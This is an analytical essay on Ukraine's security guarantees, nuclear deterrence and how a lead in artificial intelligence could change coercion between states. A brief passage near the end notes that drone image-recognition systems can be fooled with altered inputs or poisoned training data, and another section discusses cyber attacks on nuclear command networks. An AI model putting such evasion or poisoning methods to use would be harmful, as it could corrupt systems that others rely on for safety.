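Witkoff and Kushner went on to the Kremlin on 12 November. Putin told them that foreign troops in Ukraine would mean a "continuation of war" and rejected demilitarised zones between the two armies, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026). His aide Yuri Ushakov said Putin had reminded the envoys of Russia's 2021 demand that NATO pull its forces back from central and eastern Europe. Ushakov said Russia would add "fresh considerations" to that demand.

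The German newspaper *Bild* reported much larger demands from unofficial talks, including Finland's withdrawal from NATO and an end to the alliance's bases in the Baltic states. In exchange, Russia would remove its nuclear weapons from Belarus. UNN's *Not only Ukraine and the Baltic countries* cautions that this was only one of several proposals in circulation, and Adevărul's *Pretențiile Moscovei depășesc granițele Ucrainei* quotes Peskov's denial that Finland's membership was discussed at the Abu Dhabi talks. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, suspected Russia of a familiar method, asking for far too much and later presenting a smaller demand as a compromise. If the report is accurate, Russia can now bargain with the weapons it placed in Belarus in 2023.

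In Berlin on 19 November, Kushner said he believed the United States had persuaded Russia to accept guarantees based on Article 5. Zelenskyy doubted that Kyiv and Washington meant the same thing by this. He said that to him, Article 5 meant partners' troops on Ukrainian soil. NATO's treaty does not require this, but he was right that such troops are a large part of what makes Article 5 work.

Three days later the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing one source close to the negotiations, reported that Putin had privately agreed to such guarantees provided NATO put no troops or bases in Ukraine. Under the arrangement the source described, Russia would withdraw its troops from the border as soon as a ceasefire was signed. NATO would send forces into Ukraine immediately if Russia attacked again, and sanctions would return automatically if Russian troops began to mass, according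 to UA.News' *Putin agreed to security guarantees for Ukraine based on the NATO model* (2026).

Nobody has confirmed these reported concessions, and a source for the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine contradicted them within days. In Meduza's *Russia opposes granting Ukraine security guarantees modeled on NATO’s Article 5* (2026), this source describes the guarantees as essentially American support for a European force, which Russia opposes. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, publicly rejected even "quasi-membership" of NATO and said guarantees could be discussed only after Ukraine accepts that it will never join (Antena 3's *Putin a acceptat, în privat, ca Ucraina să primească garanții de securitate*). Putin might be conceding in private what his officials reject in public, but American envoys made much the same claim in August 2025 and no agreement followed.

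American negotiators have also raised full NATO membership in exchange for Ukraine giving up the rest of Donbas. Ukraine would surrender fortified land for a promise that every NATO member must ratify. Finland waited nearly 11 months between applying and joining, and Sweden waited almost 22, because Turkey and Hungary held up their applications. If Ukrainian troops left first, Ukraine could lose its defences in Donbas and then have its membership delayed by a single parliament. Ukraine would be safer if it joined before withdrawing, or if foreign troops were in the country between the withdrawal and its accession. Zelenskyy has said he would put a package to a referendum if it included guarantees, money for reconstruction and no limit on the size of the army.

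By early December the United States and European governments were preparing joint proposals for Russia, which Kushner hoped to share "very soon" (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026). He said the parties now had to put their ideas on paper to find out where they disagreed, according to the Ukrainian news digest Novosti Mira. After meeting NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Alexus Grynkewich, Zelenskyy said on 30 November that the guarantees had become more specific, but gave no details (Meduza, *Trump envoy Jared Kushner says the U.S. and Ukraine are moving closer*, 2026).

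Witkoff and Kushner then met the British, French and German national security advisers in Washington. They announced no clauses, guarantees or date for further talks, according to Fakti.bg's *Witkoff and Kushner Discussed Ending the War with Three Countries*. Meanwhile, Russian officials said they could not negotiate with Macron or with Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, citing a fake transcript of a conversation between the two. Sources close to the Kremlin said the idea for it came from a company that works for Putin's administration (Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026)). Burnham and Macron lead two of the countries most likely to send troops.

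### Would a patron that stayed out fight next time?

For almost five years, the governments backing Ukraine have refused to fight Russia, partly for fear of nuclear war. Russia would still have its nuclear weapons after a ceasefire, so Putin could reasonably doubt that these governments would fight him if he attacked again.

A signed defense guarantee might protect a state better because it gives the patron more to lose by not acting. If the United States promised to defend Ukraine and then did nothing, Poland and Japan would have reason to doubt their own guarantees. A patron's past restraint need not make a later promise ineffective. The United States never fought to free the Baltic states from Soviet rule, yet they joined NATO in 2004 and Russia has not openly invaded them. But they joined when Russia was weaker and at peace with the alliance, and NATO has since stationed troops there.

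Stationing European troops in Ukraine during a ceasefire would also leave Putin to decide whether to risk a wider war. Russia would have to attack those troops or go around them to resume the fighting, whereas NATO could have intervened during the war only by attacking Russian forces already in Ukraine.

A patron's promise to defend a state can deter even an attacker who doubts it. Suppose, for illustration, that Russia would gain 10 units from a successful attack if the patron stayed out and lose 50 if the patron fought. If *p* is the probability that the patron fights, Russia's expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*. The attack is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

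Ukraine would want much better odds than that, because it would suffer most if the promise failed. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, joked that it took only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Zelenskyy could therefore be right that an American promise is inadequate, even if it would probably deter Putin. Putin might also misjudge the odds, as he misjudged the invasion when he expected to take Kyiv within days.

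Foreign troops are the usual way to make such a promise more believable. Schelling wrote that the small American garrison in Cold War Berlin could not stop a Soviet attack, but that its soldiers' deaths would force the United States to respond. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disagree, arguing that small forces deter poorly because an attacker can defeat them quickly and complete its conquest before the patron can respond. A patron may also withdraw after losing soldiers, as the United States did from Beirut within months of a 1983 bombing that killed 241 of its servicemen. A European force would therefore need enough troops and air defences to slow a Russian advance, and orders to fight if attacked.

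A promise to send forces only after an attack is much less convincing. Governments would have to send them into a war while Russia was making nuclear threats and firing at the airfields where they would land. They refused to take a very similar decision in 2022. A Russian withdrawal from the border would give them some warning of a new attack, but Russia could bring its troops back faster than several parliaments could agree to send theirs.

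Ukraine has better reason to trust a promise of weapons, since its backers kept sending them through years of Russian threats. They could strengthen the promise by filling Ukrainian depots with ammunition, handing over missiles and giving permission for strikes before an attack. Frightened leaders then couldn't withhold what Ukraine already had. RBC-Ukraine's source says Kyiv's "Plan B", if it cannot join NATO, is to combine guarantees with a large army. The army is the more dependable part of that plan, although Ukraine would still need foreign money to pay for it and American data for missile warnings.

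### Could Ukraine build its own bomb?

With its own nuclear weapon, Ukraine would not have to depend on anyone's promise, but it would be in great danger while building one. In November 2024 the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Yizhak estimated that Ukraine could make a crude bomb within months, using plutonium from its power reactors. The foreign ministry replied that Ukraine had no such plans.

His estimate looks optimistic. Ukraine would first have to build a plant to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel, and plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into a reliable weapon than the purer plutonium made for bombs. North Korea already had a suitable reactor and a separation plant when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, but it did not test a bomb until October 2006. Ukraine has more engineers and industry than North Korea had, but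 Russian missiles can reach all of its factories.

The legal obstacle is smaller. A state may leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and invasion by a nuclear power would be a strong example. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Ukraine would need far longer than that to build a weapon, so it would have to either give notice early and warn Russia, or start secretly and break the treaty.

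Sanctions over a bomb programme could hurt Ukraine more than they hurt North Korea. American law generally requires the United States to cut off military aid to a non-nuclear state that tests a bomb, and Ukraine depends on the United States for Patriot missiles. Foreign suppliers would also probably stop selling fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, which generate about half of its electricity. European governments might be more forgiving towards a country under attack, but a bomb programme would divide them.

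The greatest danger in seeking nuclear weapons is a preventive attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Putin said in October 2024 that Russia would not let Ukraine acquire nuclear weapons under any circumstances. He is already using almost every conventional weapon he has against Ukraine, so a Ukrainian nuclear weapons programme might give him a reason for the nuclear strike he has so far avoided.

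If Ukraine did succeed in building a few hidden bombs, they might deter Russia from trying to take Kyiv again, but they would be less useful against drone attacks or the seizure of a border village. Russia's own arsenal did not stop Ukrainian troops from entering the Kursk region, and a far smaller Ukrainian arsenal would hardly do better against limited attacks.

### Do other states now want nuclear weapons?

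Polls show considerable public support for nuclear weapons in some exposed countries, but they are only weak evidence that the war in Ukraine caused it. In December 2021, before the invasion, 71 per cent of South Koreans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that their country should have its own bomb. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76 per cent in favour in 2025. A five-point rise is small when the surveys come from different pollsters, and North Korea's growing arsenal and doubts about Trump could explain it as well as Ukraine could. Support is much lower among South Korean specialists, about a third of whom favoured a national bomb in a CSIS survey published in 2024.

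The connection with the war is clearer in Ukraine, where the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found in December 2024 that 73 per cent of respondents wanted to restore the country's nuclear status. In October, Zelenskyy had said that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO to protect it, and then explained that he was choosing NATO.

Government policy has changed less than one might expect from public opinion. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility of South Korea building its own nuclear weapons in January 2023, but three months later he reaffirmed the country's non-nuclear commitments in return for a bigger role in American nuclear planning. In 2025 his successor's government obtained American support for a path to uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The government says it wants them for civilian purposes, though both would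 shorten the time it would need to build a weapon.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. He was discussing protection by France's arsenal at the time and did not say Poland would build its own bomb. Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion by joining NATO.

By early December 2026 no government had openly started a weapons programme and given Ukraine's fate as its reason. A secret programme might not have been detected yet, and leaders who want a bomb can also point to Iraq and Libya, whose rulers fell to foreign attack after giving up their weapons programmes. So far, governments frightened by Ukraine's experience have mostly looked for a stronger patron. They might seek nuclear weapons instead if the United States gave Ukraine a guarantee and then failed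 to honour it.

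## What would change if one side also led in artificial intelligence?

The United States, one of Ukraine's patrons, was already an AI-leading power during the war, meaning a state whose most capable AI systems, and its use of them, are well ahead of its rivals'. Russia was far behind, yet fear of Russian escalation still led Washington to keep its troops out of the war and, for more than two years, to forbid strikes into Russia with American weapons. The war is therefore direct evidence about a patron that leads in AI, but only indirect evidence about an attacker that does.

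### When the patron leads

In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss why a lead in AI helps so little against a nuclear power. A nuclear power has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. Its rivals then have to be careful about anything it considers vital, however advanced their technology. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow. In his view, confrontations between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will accept more risk.

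No public evidence suggests that American AI could have located all of Russia's submarines and mobile missiles during the war, so Ukraine's experience does not show what a much larger lead would do. A moderate lead might even make a weaker nuclear power more dangerous. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that if automation gives one side a big conventional advantage, the other may rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. Stulberg has a similar worry about Russia, whose neighbours are acquiring cheap, increasingly autonomous long-range missiles. These are forecasts, but they fit the autumn of 2022, when Russia made its most alarming nuclear threats while its army was retreating.

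### Could a machine make a nuclear threat believable?

A nuclear power that is falling behind could also use AI to make its threats more convincing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Putin's threats were hard to believe partly because he would still have had to choose to carry them out. They would be easier to believe if he handed that choice to a computer and could no longer back down.

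Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one variant Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other AI systems would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

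The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, that rose to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the launch was automatic than when Putin decided.

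The wording of that experiment stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the phrase and repeated the test in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read all three versions.

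| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs' estimates of how likely a computer was to launch did not differ significantly from their estimates for Putin. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

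Britain has promised to defend Estonia, so its politicians would probably yield more readily over a country like Ukraine, which it has not promised to defend. But respondents learned from the scenario that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on, and a real government would find that hard to verify.

A leader may also be unwilling to build such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to machines. Even the Soviet "Dead Hand" left the last step to a person. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command, but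 they do not list Russia. Still, Putin kept tight control of his nuclear weapons throughout the war in Ukraine, so he is unlikely to give that control to a machine.

More worryingly, explicit threats impressed respondents more than vague ones did in all three experimental studies. Putin's vague threats let him avoid acting when Ukraine's patrons ignored them, but they may also have frightened the patrons less than explicit ones would have.

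### When the coercer leads

No war has yet involved a nuclear-armed attacker with a large lead in AI over its victim's backers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of advantage that such a state might gain. The lesser, "subnuclear dominance", would let it subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation. They expect advantages on this scale to come from very advanced AI, above all from superintelligence, which would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

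An attacker that led in AI could coerce a non-nuclear state with dominance below the nuclear level alone. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are fairly reassuring about AI because a nuclear power can always threaten to retaliate, but a country like Ukraine cannot. It would depend on its patrons, and the attacker might keep them out by winning before they could decide to help, by making them doubt their own nuclear forces, or by controlling AI services that the victim relied on.

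### Winning before the patrons decide

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, examines how AI affects four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. A large enough lead in several of them could shorten a war. The attacker might coordinate more drones than human pilots could fly, find the defender's air-defence launchers within hours and disrupt its communications at the same time.

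Numbers matter a great deal in drone warfare. In an example from the report, retold by ScienceBlog, 950 cheap drones defeat an opponent whose drones are individually better. The model behind it dates from the First World War and is presumably Frederick Lanchester's "square law". Suppose side A has *A* drones of effectiveness *a*, side B has *B* drones of effectiveness *b*, and every drone can attack any enemy drone. Then A loses drones at the rate *bB* and B loses them at the rate *aA*. The difference *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle, and A wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². A side with three times as many drones therefore wins if each enemy drone is less than nine times as effective as each of its own.

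An attacker that used AI to speed up its factories could benefit from this. But large numbers of cheap weapons also suit a poor defender, as Ukraine has found. Stulberg reports that drones and robots now cause nearly 80 per cent of the destruction on the battlefield, and that both armies use semi-autonomous tools supported by AI. One common use is to guide a drone over the last stretch of its flight, when jamming often cuts its pilot's radio link. Onboard software recognises the target and keeps steering towards it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

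Russia has the same kind of technology, yet its army was advancing very slowly by the end of 2026. Drones make it hard to assemble troops for an attack without the enemy seeing and hitting them, so AI has probably helped the defender at least as much as the attacker. That is the best reason to doubt that an AI lead would bring a quick victory. But neither Russia nor Ukraine had a large lead, so their stalemate is weak evidence about the effect of one.

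### Too short a war to learn from

Even a modest lead could matter if it shortened the war, because Ukraine's patrons needed time to learn which weapons they could safely send. In the earlier example with invented numbers, both patrons put the risk of nuclear use at 1/(20 + *n*) after *n* uneventful crossings of a red line, and the cautious patron acted only if that risk was below 4 per cent.

If the war ends after two crossings, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, so the cautious patron never acts. The result depends on how firmly the patrons hold their first belief. If they hold it half as firmly, each crossing counts twice as much, and the estimate after *n* crossings becomes 1/(20 + 2*n*).

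| Uneventful crossings before the war ends | Estimate with a firm belief | Estimate with a belief half as firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.1% |

A cautious patron that was more open-minded would act after three crossings, but it too would stay out of a war with only two. The patrons could draw lessons from an earlier war, such as the one in Ukraine, and start with a lower estimate. But those lessons would be less useful against an attacker with new AI weapons, since its limits might differ from Russia's.

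The bold patron is willing to act from the start, but its help may also come too late. Ukraine waited months for HIMARS launchers and Patriot air defense systems, and it survived long enough to use them because Russia failed to topple its government in the first days. In a three-week war, Ukraine would have had to fight almost entirely with the weapons it already had.

### Threatening the patrons' own nuclear forces

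If an attacker could destroy or block a patron's nuclear weapons, the patron would have more to fear from helping. Lalwani describes three ways to do this: finding and destroying the whole arsenal in one strike, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that AI-assisted decisions could make a major war more likely.

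Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. He thinks such strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and satellite lasers might detect a submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The radar satellites could also look for missile launchers on roads, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop missiles that survived the strike and were launched.

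His argument depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless because the defender must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar the attacker spends. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage.

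Pimpale's own figures give some reason to doubt so large a fall. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that work free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of what the companies spend now, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, while his interceptor example needs a factor of 100. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper as well, partly because much of the price of aerospace components reflects engineering and testing rather than materials. But even with everything else free, production costs would have to fall by a factor of roughly 30 to 50 to match his example.

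Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress the physical difficulties of destroying another state's nuclear forces. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine at the same moment, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. It would also have to destroy any mobile launchers, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. The other side could respond cheaply with decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers.

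They consider cyber attacks on command networks the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, as evidence that AI can find software flaws that an attacker might use to confuse or delay a warning system. But nuclear powers use separate networks and different software, partly to survive such an attack. British submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell their commanders to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed.

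The danger is greater for patrons with smaller arsenals. Suppose an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of each country's deployed warheads. By the January 2026 estimates, the United States would have 177 left, France 28 and Britain 12. Any of these could still devastate several cities, but a reckless attacker might hope that its missile defences could stop 12. Britain also keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and usually only one is on patrol. An attacker that learned to track that one submarine could threaten the whole British deterrent long before it could threaten the American one. Britain was bolder than the United States about sending missiles to Ukraine, so the first patron to lose confidence in its arsenal might be the one a victim relied on most.

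Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike would be worth anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would make little difference, because even a few surviving warheads would do unacceptable damage. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a coercer and its opponents both shared the American view, the threat of a strike that could not fully disarm a patron might still frighten it.

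Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises a more basic objection from Geist, a RAND researcher. He thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching, by producing better decoys and false signals. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a "fog of war machine" of this kind, but list it among the dangers. It could do both harm and good, since poor information makes a patron more likely to misread an exercise as an attack but also makes an attacker less likely to attempt a disarming strike.

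The main reason to take the danger seriously is speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up research, a rival might find a way to track the submarines long before the United States could replace them. Winter-Levy adds that better analysis of existing satellite and sensor data might leave no visible trace, so the patron might not know it needed to respond.

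A patron might also become more cautious before any such breakthrough. Governments can count missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that they have no reliable way to measure AI power. An attacker could therefore exaggerate its lead, and a patron already worried about escalation might not want to test the claim.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a remedy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly of power through AI, starting with covert cyber attacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. This offers little reassurance to a non-nuclear state, because a patron that hesitated to let Ukraine hit a Russian airfield would also hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. It might be more willing to launch a secret cyber attack, as the United States was willing to give Ukraine secret help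 with targeting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather the United States made its own AI industry more resilient and developed defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. That would require less courage from a frightened government, but it would take longer.

### Controlling AI services the victim needs

Many AI models run on the developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. The developer can cut off a customer at once, slow the service or quietly provide a weaker version, and a government with authority over the developer may be able to order it to do so. The victim would lose the service without anyone firing a shot, and might not be able to tell a deliberate restriction from a fault, as Ukraine found with its American satellite links and missile warnings.

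Companies have already cut off military users. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Israel is one of the closest partners of the United States, so a close partnership does not guarantee continued access to American companies' services. Ukraine also depends on American software. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said in 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, although he had an interest in exaggerating its role.

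Access to the most capable models may be narrower still, because a developer can sell a limited version to the public and reserve the full version for itself and a few approved customers. Some allies have had privileged access. In 2024, for example, the British government's AI Safety Institute tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. But a government that tests a model learns what the model can do without gaining any right to use it in a war, and NATO's treaty doesn't grant that right either.

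A security guarantee from the United States also need not bring equal access to American AI. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of advanced AI chips and of the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Its 18 favoured partners included Britain, France and Germany but not Poland or the Baltic states, which are also in NATO and much closer to Russia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

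In these examples the supplier was a patron or a company in a patron's country. An attacker could use the same method only if its victim had come to rely on its technology. Ukraine, for example, relied on Russian gas long after its first disputes with Moscow, because the gas was cheap and the pipelines were already built. A country might choose a neighbour's AI for similar reasons.

The main weakness of cutting off a country's access to AI is that the victim could often find a substitute. Some developers publish the parameters of their models, and anyone who has downloaded such an "open-weight" model can keep running it on their own computers. The recognition software on a drone also works without a connection. A cut-off would therefore probably harm drones already at the front less than tasks that need the largest models, such as finding flaws in government networks before an attacker does.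 A supplier that used its service to coerce one customer would also frighten away others.

### What a non-nuclear state can do before a crisis

The choices below follow from the experience of Ukraine and the research on AI, but no state has tried them against an AI-leading attacker.

| Choice | What it would help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock foreign weapons and obtain strike permission in advance | A war too short for patrons to decide | Money, concessions to the patrons, and weapons that age in storage |
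| Make cheap drones and decoys in large numbers | A rapid advance and better enemy sensors | Constant redesign, and factories within the attacker's range |
| Train units to fight without central orders | Jamming and cyber attacks | Less political control over escalation |
| Run open-weight models on its own computers | Loss of foreign AI services | Weaker models, expensive chips and vulnerable data centres |
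| Use AI suppliers from several countries | A cut-off by one government | Higher bills and more places from which secrets can leak |
| Make concessions to the likely attacker | The war itself | Loss of independence, with no assurance that the demands will end |

Advance permission to use a patron's weapons would matter more than it did for Ukraine, because a short war might leave no time to ask again. The state should seek it first from the boldest patron. But patrons resist giving up control, and a likely attacker may portray the stockpiled weapons as preparation for war. The state might have to accept a patron's limits on which targets it can strike, though it would prefer to decide for itself.

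Burdette and his RAND colleagues recommend that American forces use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyber attack and "mission command", in which officers receive a goal and choose how to reach it. A smaller country could apply much of this advice at lower cost. Decoys are especially attractive because image-recognition systems are easy to fool in some conditions. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that an opponent could mislead these systems with specially altered inputs or corrupt their training data. An attacker with a large lead in AI would presumably have better-protected systems than the ones they examined, so the smaller country would have to keep testing whether its deceptions still worked.

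Mission command conflicts with the patrons' desire to control escalation. Washington objected when Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars, and a brigade that can fight without orders from the capital can also hit a target that the capital would have spared. The state could keep its longest-range missiles under central control and let local commanders decide only when to use shorter-range weapons, but it might then be unable to fire the long-range missiles if the attacker cut its communications.

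A state that planned to rely on AI models it ran itself would also have to prepare in peacetime. It would have to buy chips while suppliers were still willing to sell them, train its own engineers and spread its computers over several sites, perhaps including some in a patron's country. Computers abroad would be safer from missiles, but the state would again depend on a foreign government, which it was trying to avoid.
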